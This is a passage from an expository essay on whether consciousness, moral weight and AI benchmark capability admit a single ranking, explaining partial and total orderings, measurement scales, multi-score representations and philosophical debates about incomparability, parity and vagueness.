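# Whether Consciousness, Moral Weight and AI Capability Can Be Ranked on a Single Scale

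## The question and the concepts it needs

A score is a rule that gives each item in a collection one real number. Exam marks and credit ratings are scores, and researchers have built others for the consciousness of hospital patients, the moral importance of animals and the abilities of AI systems. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a score ranks every pair of items, including any that have no order of their own. Some philosophers and scientists think such pairs exist.

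A person in a vivid dream may see a whole landscape and feel afraid in it, yet not hear the telephone by the bed. A patient under light sedation can answer the anaesthetist's question while experiencing rather little. It is not obvious that either is in a higher state of consciousness, or that the two states are equal.

A human and an octopus are harder to compare. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) write that the question of whether the human is more conscious "barely makes sense". An octopus has a ring of nerves around the top of its arms that works somewhat independently of its brain, and Birch and colleagues raise the possibility, without endorsing it, that one octopus has two or even nine conscious perspectives. It is unclear whether that would be more or less consciousness than a human has.

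The last pair is two AI models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2026. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a report by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives results for both. With Neon at its highest effort setting, Neon leads on coding, 59 to 55, and Carbon leads slightly on a test of visual reasoning, 28.4% to 28.0%. The company's overall index has Neon at 61 and Carbon at 60. Neon's higher overall score does not by itself establish that it is the more capable model.

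Must "which is higher?" have an answer for each of these pairs? That depends on what kind of ordering the things have.

### Total and partial orderings

Every ranking rests on a relation of the form "at least as high as". For the relation to be consistent, if A is at least as high as B, and B is at least as high as C, then A must be at least as high as C. Rock, paper and scissors can't be ranked by strength because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

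A total ordering is a consistent ranking in which, for any two items, one is at least as high as the other. Height orders people in this way. Pick any two people, and either one is taller or they are the same height. (The term covers rankings with ties, although many mathematicians reserve it for rankings without them.)

A partial ordering is also consistent, but it may leave some pairs unranked. For example, we could count one cardboard box as at least as big as another when the other fits inside it, treating boxes of identical shape and size as fitting each other. A shoebox fits inside a removal crate, so the crate is bigger. But a poster carton measuring 100 by 10 by 10 centimetres and a hatbox measuring 40 by 40 by 20 centimetres don't fit inside each other either way round. They are incomparable, meaning that neither is higher than the other in the respect compared, and they are not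 equal in it.

The words "in the respect compared" matter because two boxes can be ranked by volume even when neither fits inside the other. The carton holds 10,000 cubic centimetres and the hatbox 32,000, so the carton ranks below the hatbox by volume. Any box that fits inside another has the smaller volume, but the carton does not fit inside the hatbox despite its smaller volume.

Most things people want to rank differ in several ways at once. Suppose someone is choosing between flats and cares about rent, floor area and distance from work. One flat dominates another if it is at least as good on all three dimensions and better on at least one. Dominance is useful because we can apply it without deciding how much rent an extra square metre is worth. It yields a partial ordering, which often leaves many pairs unranked.

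Birch and colleagues reason in the same way about animal vision. They break the richness of visual experience into how much an animal takes in at once, how fine a difference it can notice, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. A species that does better on all three has richer visual experience overall. If one species takes in more but another sees finer differences, they suggest that it may be better to compare the components separately. A similar conflict between the senses seems likely even for familiar animals. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual experiences.

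Two things can still be comparable when neither dominates the other. A flat that costs one euro more a month than another but has thirty extra square metres does not dominate it, yet almost any tenant would call it better. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index, with the top result on four of the nine component tests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it by three points on a separate coding index. Neither model dominates the other across all those tests, but one could still be more capable overall if there is a correct way to weigh the tests against each other. Much of the dispute about unrankable things is about whether such weights exist or whether somebody has to choose them.

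### What a missing answer could mean

Two things are not necessarily equal just because nobody can say which is higher. If two rods are equal in length, anything longer than one is also longer than the other. The same condition does not hold for the sizes of the poster carton and the hatbox. If the poster carton were stretched to 110 centimetres, it would be bigger than the original carton, which would fit inside it, but not bigger than the hatbox, which still would not fit. The original carton and the hatbox are therefore not equal in size.

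Failing to detect a difference between two things does not show that they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that physical comparisons reveal only approximate equality, and that if A is approximately equal to B, and B to C, A may still not be approximately equal to C. In a row of a hundred rods, for example, each could look the same length as the next even though the first and last obviously differ.

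Another possibility is that a ranking exists but is unknown. Cleopatra and Nefertiti each had a height, so there is an answer to which of them was taller, but nobody has the measurements. More evidence would help, at least in principle. Some of the uncertainty about the two Gemini models is of this sort. A gap of 0.4 percentage points on a visual test is small enough that a second run might reverse it, because models vary from run to run. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which had each model attempt 161 scientific-image tasks three times, found models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once but differed a good deal in how consistently they solved them. Scores also depend on the effort setting. At its second-highest setting, Neon scored 33.4% on the visual reasoning test, five points above Carbon. A comparison therefore has to specify the setting of each model before asking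 which is higher.

The remaining possibility is that there is no fact that either is higher or that they are equal. Perfect measurements would not change this, just as knowing the exact dimensions of the carton and the hatbox does not rank them. Birch and colleagues make a claim of this kind about the human and the octopus. They admit that much about octopuses is unknown, including whether an octopus has a single perspective. But they object to a single scale because they think any such scale would leave out important ways in which conscious lives differ, and knowing more about octopuses would not change that.

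These possibilities are easy to confuse because in each case the person asking hesitates and cannot say which item ranks higher. Philosophers disagree about how to tell them apart, and some attribute many of the hard cases to vagueness in words like "higher".

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even when things have an order, the numbers assigned to them can carry more or less information. The standard classification of measurement scales comes from an argument about measuring experience. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years of debate, much of it about a scale of loudness, the members still disagreed. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that they were arguing about the word "measurement",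 and that there are several kinds of measurement. The kinds differ in how much the numbers could change without losing information about the things measured.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, runs from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond, with quartz at 7 and topaz at 8. These numbers show that topaz is harder than quartz, but not that the difference in hardness between them is the same as the difference between quartz and the mineral at 6. Squaring every number on the scale would keep the order the same, so the scale would work just as well.

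On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, and the two rises are again equal. Ratios change in the conversion. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention and not an absence of temperature; in Fahrenheit the two readings are 140 and 86. Calendar dates work in the same way. Values on an interval scale can be converted by any formula *x*′ = *ax* + *b* with *a* positive, which changes the unit and the zero point.

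A ratio scale has a zero that is not set by convention, and the only permitted change is to multiply every value by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. Length, weight, duration and temperature in kelvins are all measured on ratio scales. If one plank is twice as long as another in one unit, it is twice as long in every unit.

People most often overlook these differences when they take averages. Suppose one box holds a piece of talc and a diamond, with Mohs numbers 1 and 10, and another holds two stones of hardness 6. The averages are 5.5 and 6, so the second box seems harder on average. An ordinal scale permits squaring all the numbers, which changes the averages to 50.5 and 36. Now the first box seems harder, although the stones are the same. Stevens thought that, strictly, researchers should not take means of ordinal data, but he granted that doing so often led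 to fruitful results and saw little purpose in outlawing it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his classification to guide the design of statistical software, and complain that it ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection is largely about which methods an analyst may use, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic in the stones example.

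The classification is cumulative. An interval scale needs everything an ordinal scale needs, plus a way of telling when differences are equal, and a ratio scale also needs a way of telling when ratios are equal. The claim that a chicken's welfare counts for a third as much as a human's is therefore much stronger than the claim that the human's counts for more. If two things are incomparable, they can't be ranked against each other even on an ordinal scale.

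### Consciousness, global states and contents

"Conscious" has several meanings, and a ranking by one may differ from a ranking by another. The most basic is phenomenal consciousness. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* opens with the question of whether there is something it is like to be an octopus, a bee or a snail.

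A conscious person has particular experiences, such as seeing a face, tasting pineapple or feeling a pain, which are called the contents of consciousness. The person is also in an overall condition that researchers call a global state of consciousness. The philosopher McKilliam (2020), in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, lists alert wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep, mild anaesthesia and coma as examples. Some of these are ways of being unconscious, so a global state is not just a kind of experience. McKilliam defines a global state by which capacities related to consciousness a creature has available at the time, such as directing attention or acting on what it perceives. Other researchers define global states differently, and no definition is generally accepted.

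Contents and global states can vary independently. In a masking experiment, a researcher flashes a picture and quickly follows it with another pattern, so the viewer sees the picture only dimly or not at all. The viewer's awareness of the picture changes from trial to trial, but the viewer stays wide awake throughout. Evidence that one picture was "more conscious" than another, which is a claim about a single content, is therefore not evidence that a waking person is "more conscious" than a sleeping one, which is a claim about a whole creature.

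The dreamer and the sedated patient differ in global state, while the human and the octopus differ more broadly, in the kinds of conscious life typical of their species. Birch and colleagues therefore propose describing each species by a profile, which lists values for separate dimensions without adding them up into one number. Their dimensions include richness of perception, unity of experience at a given moment, and self-awareness.

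### The question in two parts

The first part of the question is whether a score requires a total ordering of the things it scores. The example of the boxes suggests that the answer depends on the kind of score. An exact score gives one item at least as high a number as another if and only if the first actually ranks at least as high. It requires a total ordering because the real numbers are totally ordered. A one-way score preserves every actual ranking but also ranks pairs that are actually unranked, as volume does with the carton and the hatbox, and it can exist without a total ordering.

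The second part of the question is whether conscious states, moral patients (beings whose interests count morally) and AI systems in fact have a total ordering in the respect that people want to score. The answer could differ between fields and within them. For example, a human and an octopus might be incomparable in consciousness but still have a definite order in how much a given harm to each of them matters. In every case, someone who denies the ordering has to show that no fact settles how much of one dimension makes up for a lack of another. Showing that the things differ along many dimensions is not enough, because flats do too and can still be ranked. Someone who asserts the ordering has to say what fact settles the trade-off.

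## What must hold before one number can represent a ranking

Only a total ordering can have an exact score. A score is exact if *x* is at least as high as *y* if and only if *s*(*x*) ≥ *s*(*y*), where *s*(*x*) is the number that the score gives to item *x*. For any two items, one number is at least as large as the other, so one item is at least as high as the other. The ranking is therefore complete, meaning that it leaves no pair unranked. If *x* is at least as high as *y*, and *y* is at least as high as *z*, then *s*(*x*) ≥ *s*(*y*) ≥ *s*(*z*), so *x* is at least as high as *z*. The ranking is therefore also transitive, which is the formal name for consistency.

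Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) use this argument in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* to show that a person who ranks options by assigning a value to each has complete and transitive preferences. The argument holds however the values are computed, whether by a plain average or an elaborate statistical model.

### Three profiles with no exact score

Suppose that A scores (8, 3) on two dimensions, B scores (3, 8) and C scores (7, 2). Suppose also that dominance is all there is to the ranking, so no fact settles how many points on one dimension make up for a point on the other. A dominates C because it is higher on both dimensions. B is incomparable with both A and C because it is lower than each of them on the first dimension and higher on the second.

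Being incomparable can't be a way of being equal. B is incomparable to both A and C, and if that made it equal to both, A and C would be equal to each other. But A is higher than C.

No exact score exists for these profiles, because any number for B would rank it against A. We can still compute a score, commonly by choosing a weight *w* between 0 and 1, multiplying the first value by *w* and the second by 1 − *w*, and adding the results. A then gets 3 + 5*w*, B gets 8 − 5*w*, and C gets 2 + 5*w*.

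| Weight on first value | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | B, A, C |
| 0.55 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 4.75 | A, B, C |
| 0.8 | 7 | 4 | 6 | A, C, B |

A leads C by exactly one point at every weight, so that lead comes from the profiles and not from the choice of *w*. B's position in each row of the table does depend on the *w* somebody chose. B comes first if *w* is below 0.5, ties with A at 0.5, comes second between 0.5 and 0.6, ties with C at 0.6, and comes last above 0.6.

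### When a total ordering is enough

Conversely, every total ordering of a finite collection has an exact score. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by giving the number 1 to the lowest item, or to all the items tied for lowest, then 2 to the lowest of the rest, and so on until nothing remains. Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. With rows numbered from the screen and columns from the left, the seat in row *r* and column *c* gets the number 50*r* − *c* + 1. The numbers run from 1, at the right-hand end of the front row, to 2,000, at the left-hand end of the back row.

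An infinite collection may have no lowest item to start from. Fishburn, in *Ordinal measurement*, gives a construction that works for any countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered in a list, even an endless one. Tied items share an entry in the list, and the first entry is assigned ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. An item's score is the sum of the fractions assigned to all entries ranked below it, which never exceeds 1. If *x* ranks above *y*, then everything below *y* is also below *x*, and so is *y* itself, so *x* has the larger sum.

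If a collection is too large to list, a total ordering may not be enough to guarantee an exact score. The economist Gérard Debreu published the standard example in 1954. It ranks all pairs of real numbers between 0 and 1 by their first value and uses the second only to break ties, so (0.3, 0.1) ranks above (0.2, 0.9). This lexicographic order is complete and transitive, but no single-number score can represent it exactly.

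To see why, suppose it had one. For every number *x*, the pair (*x*, 1) ranks above (*x*, 0), so there is a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of *x* never overlap, because if *a* is larger than *b*, even (*a*, 0) ranks above (*b*, 1). Every gap contains a fraction, since there is a fraction between any two real numbers. Each *x* would then have a fraction of its own. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

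An exact score also requires the collection to contain a countable set of markers such that whenever *x* ranks above *y*, some marker lies between them or ties with one of them. Lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers fails this condition because it needs a separate marker for every value of the first number, and there are uncountably many. The
second dimension alone does not cause the failure, though textbooks often blame it. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, shows that some rankings of all pairs of real numbers have no ties, always rank a pair higher when either number increases, and still have exact scores.

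Debreu's example matters little for a list of patients, species or AI models, because every such list is finite. It could matter for a moral theory in which no amount of one good makes up for the smallest loss of another, if both goods vary continuously. Such a theory can rank everything, but no single number can represent that ranking exactly. Mandler points out that two numbers are enough in that case, if we compare the second numbers only when the first ones tie.

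### Scores that rank too much

A partial ordering that leaves any pair unranked has no exact score, but it can always be extended to a total ordering by adding rankings without removing any, as the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930. For a finite collection, we can take an unranked pair, put either item above the other, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until every pair is ranked. Putting *x* above *y* would create a contradiction only if *y* already ranked at least as high as *x*, which can't be the case if the pair is unranked. In the example, putting B above A also puts it above C, and putting B below C also puts it below A, so either choice completes the ranking. Putting B below A leaves its place relative to C undecided. For infinite collections the proof is less constructive. Mandler's short version relies on a theorem that guarantees that any set has a suitable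 ordering but doesn't show how to construct it.

Suppose someone ranks every animal species by consciousness, and the ranking is consistent and contradicts no comparison that experts accept. By Szpilrajn's theorem, such a ranking exists whether or not the species already had a total ordering, so finding one is no evidence that they did.

A one-way score is a numerical version of such an extension. Fishburn notes that a countable collection has a one-way score as long as the comparisons never run in a circle. The weighted sums above are one-way scores for dominance whenever *w* is strictly between 0 and 1, because raising either value then raises the sum. At *w* = 1 the second value drops out, so (8, 3) gets the same number as (8, 2) even though (8, 3) dominates.

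One-way scores can be very useful even though part of their ranking reflects a choice. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2021) discusses an example widely used in science, the Shannon entropy of a probability distribution, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. It builds on a partial ordering in which one distribution is at least as uncertain as another if someone guessing the outcome does no better with it, however many guesses are allowed. Consider two lotteries with three outcomes each, the first with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the second with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With one guess, the best success rates are 60% and 50%, so the second lottery seems more uncertain. With two guesses, they are 80% and 90%, so the first seems more uncertain, and the lotteries are therefore incomparable under the partial ordering.

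Shannon entropy ranks them anyway, with the first lottery slightly more uncertain at 1.371 bits to the second's 1.361. Another standard measure, the Rényi entropy of order two, depends on how likely two independent draws are to match. That chance is 44% for the first lottery and 42% for the second, so by this measure the second is more uncertain. Both measures agree with the underlying ordering on every pair it ranks, but they can disagree here because it doesn't rank this pair.

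Scientists often use entropy to find the most uncertain distribution that fits what they know, and a one-way score is safe for this purpose. Hack and colleagues prove that the item with the highest one-way score is always undominated, meaning that nothing else in the collection ranks above it. If something did, it would have a higher score. They also prove the converse, that a score must be one-way if it never contradicts the ordering and its top item is undominated in every collection.

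The same idea appeared earlier in economics. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of choice between gambles for people who cannot compare every pair of options. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that maximising a single one-way score, as in Aumann's approach, leads to an option the person could reasonably pick, but the score does not show which pairs the person could not compare.

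A weighted sum may also miss other options that are just as defensible. Neither A nor B dominates the profile (5, 5), but its weighted sum is 5 at every weight, while the better of A and B always has at least 5.5, so no choice of *w* puts (5, 5) first. Multiplying the two values is also a one-way score when the values are positive, and it puts (5, 5) first, with 25 against 24 for both A and B. So the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of weights.

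### Using several scores at once

A set of scores can keep the information that a single score loses. The set is an exact representation of a partial ordering if *x* ranks at least as high as *y* when, and only when, every score in the set gives *x* at least as high a number. For A, B and C, the two original values form such a set, since A is ahead of C on both and B's position differs between them. For the lotteries, the success rates with one guess and with two form such a set after we reverse their signs so that a higher number means more uncertainty.

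A set of scores can always represent an ordering exactly, even when a single score cannot. In a construction cited by Hack and colleagues, each item has its own score, which gives 1 to everything at least as high as that item and 0 to everything else. If *x* is at least as high as *y*, then *x* gets a 1 on every score where *y* does. If it is not, *y*'s own score gives *y* a 1 and *x* a 0. The construction assumes only that the ordering is consistent, so anyone who doubts that a total ordering exists can still use a set of scores.

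*Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) relates the number of scores needed to represent a partial ordering to the ordering's dimension. The mathematicians Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller defined dimension in 1941 as the smallest number of total orderings that together agree on exactly the comparisons in the partial ordering. A finite collection needs only finitely many scores, but it may need more than two. Candeal gives an example with six items, which has the same structure as the following case. Three people each speak one language, French, German or Italian, and three others each speak a different pair of these languages. One person ranks at least as high as another if they speak every language the other does. The person who speaks only French ranks below the two who speak French and another language, and is incomparable with the one who speaks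 German and Italian.

Two scores can't represent this ordering. The French speaker is not below the German–Italian speaker, so at least one score must rank the French speaker higher. Likewise, at least one score must rank the German speaker above the French–Italian speaker. If the same score did both, the French speaker would rank above the German–Italian speaker, who ranks at least as high as the German speaker, who would rank above the French–Italian speaker, who ranks at least as high as the French speaker. The French speaker would then rank above himself, which is impossible. The same argument applies to the Italian speaker, so each of the three people who speak only one language needs a separate score. Three scores are enough, one for each language. With infinitely many languages, no finite number of scores would be enough, and Candeal gives an infinite ordering of this kind.

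The members of an exact set need not be one-way scores themselves. The first value, for example, gives (8, 3) and (8, 2) the same number, so someone who maximised only that value could choose (8, 2), the dominated profile. Evren identifies this problem in some of the sets economists use for choices between gambles, and works out when every member of the set can be a one-way score. Decision rules that use sets of weights, which a later section covers, depend on such details.

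### Small differences

B could have a definite place in the ranking that we can't detect. Suppose an observer compares rods of 10, 10.7 and 11.4 millimetres but notices only differences of more than one millimetre. The observer can tell that the longest rod is longer than the shortest, but can't rank the middle one against either. This is the same pattern as A, B and C, yet the rods have a total ordering by length, and the observer's eyesight is too coarse to reveal all of it.

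Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, studied rankings of this kind because economists usually assumed that indifference is transitive, even though people can't discriminate perfectly between the values of things. In a semiorder, *x* ranks above *y* if and only if its number exceeds *y*'s by more than a fixed margin. Together, the numbers and the margin fully represent the partial ordering. This is consistent with the proof at the start, because the numbers are not an exact score for the observer's ranking. The middle rod has a larger number than the shortest, but the observer does not rank it higher.

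A semiorder uses the same margin for every item. Fishburn also describes a more flexible version, the interval order, which gives each item its own range of numbers. One item ranks above another only if its whole range lies above the other's. The ranges could represent measurement errors of different sizes, and B might then be unranked only because its range is wide.

With three items we can't tell this apart from incomparability, but with a fourth we can. Add D = (2, 7), which B dominates and which is incomparable with A and C. Suppose ranges could represent all four profiles. A's range would lie wholly above C's. Since A does not rank above D, the top of D's range would be at least as high as the bottom of A's, and so above all of C's range. B's range would lie above all of D's, and so above all of C's. But B does not rank above C. So no set of ranges fits, and imprecise knowledge of one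 underlying quantity cannot explain this pattern, at least if the imprecision takes the form of a range for each item.

### Comparisons that run in a circle

Incomparability is a failure of completeness. A score can also fail because the comparisons are not transitive, even when every pair has a clear winner. For example, three six-sided dice can each carry three numbers, with each number on two faces. The red die has 2, 4 and 9, the blue die has 1, 6 and 8, and the green die has 3, 5 and 7. Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each in five of the nine equally likely combinations.

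Suppose we call one die stronger than another if it wins more often when the two are rolled against each other. Three dice can then form a cycle, with red stronger than blue, blue stronger than green, and green stronger than red. No scores can represent this, because red's score would have to be higher than blue's, blue's higher than green's, and green's higher than red's. Le, who uses such dice in a speculative theory of experience in *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness*, points out that equal scores would also be wrong, because they would describe the dice as evenly matched. More rolls would not help, since we already know all the odds.

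The remedies for incomparability don't work here. A one-way score must respect every actual ranking, and no three numbers can do that when the rankings form a cycle. A set of scores fails too, because a ranking on which all the scores agree is always transitive. We can still order the dice by average roll, which gives a total ordering, but each die averages 5, so all three tie and the ordering doesn't predict which one wins.

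Combining several dimensions can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose we rank one item above another if it scores higher on most dimensions, and we compare (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). The first beats the second on two of the three dimensions, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Osborne and Rubinstein present this as the Condorcet paradox. Arrow's theorem, discussed later in connection with AI benchmarks, is a more general result about combining rankings.

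Circles are common when the comparisons come from human judgment. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire that used 36 questions to compare nine holiday packages in pairs. Only 15% of about 1,300 responses were free of intransitive judgments. A quarter of the participants gave inconsistent answers about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. That circle came from the wording, unlike the circle with the dice, which follows from the numbers on their faces. Circular answers from a panel of judges are therefore weak evidence that the things themselves have no consistent order.

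### Which uses need a total ordering

A score can rule rankings out even without a total ordering. The hatbox, for example, cannot fit inside the poster carton because its volume is larger. Similarly, A does not dominate B, because B scores higher at *w* = 0.4. A one-way score is also enough to choose an undominated option, or to record progress when a new version of something is better on some dimensions and worse on none.

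As long as the score is one-way, no item can fall below a pass mark while something it dominates passes. But which items pass may still depend on the weights. With a pass mark of 5.5, only B passes at *w* = 0.4, while at *w* = 0.8 A and C pass and B fails. If B were a job applicant, the employer could not justify the rejection by the profiles alone.

The positions in a league table describe the items only if the items have a total ordering. Concluding that two items are equal because their scores are equal also requires one, as does saying which item is higher in every pair. Averaging the scores requires an interval scale in addition, and dividing money in proportion to them requires a ratio scale, both described in the previous section.

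Every score ranks something exactly. Volume, for example, ranks boxes by how much space they take up, which gives a courier who charges by volume the total ordering they need. The courier would go wrong only by telling a customer that a carton will fit inside a hatbox because it has less volume.

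## Incomparable, equal, vague or unknown

The poster carton and the hatbox are clearly incomparable if "bigger" means that one box can hold the other. Words like "better" and "healthier" have no such exact definition. When neither of two things seems better, they may be incomparable, equal, a borderline case of "better", or ranked in a way that nobody knows. Philosophers have discussed these possibilities mainly for value, and their standard example is a choice between two careers.

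### The small-improvement argument

Suppose someone could have a successful career either as a clarinettist or as a lawyer, and neither career seems better. Now add ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither the clarinet career nor the law career is better than the other.
2. The clarinet career with the extra ten dollars is better than the clarinet career without it.
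3. The clarinet career with the extra ten dollars is not better than the law career.

So the two original careers are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would also be better than the other, and the extra ten dollars would make the clarinet career better than the law career. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the two careers in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Luce presented a similar argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

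The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the careers are equal has to reject a premise. They could say that a ten-dollar difference in salary does make one career better than the other. But then the careers would be equal at only one exact clarinet salary, since any higher salary would make the clarinet career better and any lower one would make it worse. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the example had used that salary.

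People also use "equally good" more loosely. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) imagine the chair of a hiring committee saying that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that, if so, teaching one more class would have made one CV better than the other. They suggest that small differences don't count in such a context, and that mentioning the ten dollars makes them count. On this view, the first and third premises are true by the coarse standard and the second by the fine one, but no single standard makes all three true. A score that sorts careers into a few broad grades would capture the coarse standard exactly.

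### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepted the premises and concluded that the ranking has a gap. Andersson and Herlitz quote his test in *Value Incommensurability*, which says that two options are incommensurable if neither is better and there could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. (Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably.) Constantinescu (2011) explains in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* that, on this account, the claims that the clarinet career is better, that it is worse, and that the two are equal are all false.

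Raz also had a reason to expect some options to be incomparable. If someone is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, they will probably be indignant. Raz thought that refusing to rank companionship against money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He didn't think companionship was simply worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

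If Raz is right about the careers, they have no exact score, a point that Rabinowicz makes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009).

Chang also accepts the premises, but thinks more can be said about how the careers compare. In the doctoral thesis *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argues that there is a fourth relation, being "on a par", in addition to the three that philosophers usually recognize: better, worse and equal. Two things on a par are comparable in Chang's sense, even though neither is better and they are too different to be equal.

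The main argument for parity, which Chang illustrates by comparing Mozart with a series of sculptors, also works for careers. The series begins with a clarinet career so miserable that the law career is plainly better. Each later career is slightly better in one respect, and the last is the successful clarinet career. Chang claims that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, the law career is comparable with every clarinet career in the series, including the successful one.

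Chang's argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, yet removing all the grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument may commit the same fallacy, which would explain why its main premise is so plausible.

Exact scores cannot represent the two careers even if the careers are on a par. If they had the same score, the extra ten dollars would put the clarinet career ahead, contrary to the third premise. Careers on a par are still incomparable in the sense defined earlier, although Chang reserves the word for pairs with no positive relation at all. The distinction between parity and Chang's narrower sense of incomparability matters more for choice than for scoring, because Chang thinks a rational choice between two options requires some positive relation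 between them.

### Vagueness and ignorance

Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. "Better career" could have borderline cases too. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) argues that the vagueness explanation can't easily be combined with Raz's.

He compares one fixed thing with a series of others. For example, he holds the law career fixed and imagines a series of clarinet careers that differ only in salary, from enormous to tiny. The clarinet career is better at the highest salaries, and the law career is better at the lowest. In between there may be a zone with no determinate answer.

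In what Broome calls hard indeterminacy, which is Raz's account, it is false throughout the zone that either career is better. In soft indeterminacy, it is neither true nor false that the clarinet career is better, and the same goes for the law career. One might expect a hard zone with soft edges, since it is hard to believe that one particular cent marks the boundary.

Broome argues that the mixture is impossible. At a salary on the blurred upper edge, it is false that the law career is better, because that is false everywhere in the zone and above it. But it is not false that the clarinet career is better, because the edge is blurred. By what Broome calls the collapsing principle, if it is false that *y* is higher than *x*, and not false that *x* is higher than *y*, then *x* is higher than *y*. So the clarinet career is better, which means the salary was not on a blurred edge after all.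 A zone of incomparability must therefore have sharp edges.

To defend the principle, Broome imagines a committee that has to name a suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. The candidates are Exe and Wye. The claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, but the same claim about Exe is not. The committee should obviously choose Exe, and Broome thinks this would not be obvious unless Exe were greater.

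But Exe could be the right choice just because it might be greater and Wye can't be. Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome that apparent gaps are due to vagueness, give a counterexample to the collapsing principle. While a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is not lighter than the original bronze, and it is not definitely false that it is heavier, so by the principle it is heavier. The statue is also not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not definitely false that it is lighter, so by the principle it is lighter. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd.

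The vagueness account does not need the principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the account by arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of these cases. Vagueness is familiar and undeniably exists, so using it here may be simpler than adding gaps or a fourth relation. On this account, the small-improvement argument fails because its first premise, that neither career is better, is too strong. We can say only that neither is definitely better.

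Theories of vagueness differ on whether a vague comparison has a uniquely correct score. On one common theory, "better career" can be made precise in many acceptable ways. If each way gives a total ordering of a finite list of careers, each provides an exact score, but none is uniquely correct. On Timothy Williamson's theory, a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so one ranking would be correct and an exact score would exist, but nobody could identify it.

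Even when our words are precise, we may know too little about the two careers, or about what makes a career good, to tell which is better. If the law career is better by an unknown amount, adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary will not help us decide. In this case an exact score exists, and any score we compute is an estimate that should come with a margin of error.

### The case for comparability

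Dorr and colleagues go beyond blaming vagueness for particular examples and argue that no ordinary comparative, whether "taller", "healthier" or "better", ever allows incomparability. According to their principle, Comparability, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, where F is an adjective, then one of them is at least as F as the other.

The condition excludes nonsense, such as asking whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two. The principle also requires a word to keep one meaning throughout, whereas "long" has different senses when applied to a seminar and a street. The principle also doesn't cover technical definitions, such as the logician's use of "at least as strong as" to mean "entails". Calling one box "bigger" only when the other fits inside it would be another such definition.

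The first argument for the principle is that people infer without hesitation from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's. The inference sounds valid, but it wouldn't be if the papers could be incomparable, because the first statement could then be true and the second false. People don't make this kind of inference with relations that can fail to hold in either direction. For example, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

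An opponent could reply that anyone who compares two students' papers takes for granted that they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A− for the course." It sounds fine even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate. If the speaker were assuming that the papers are comparable, a listener who doubted this should object, but nobody would.

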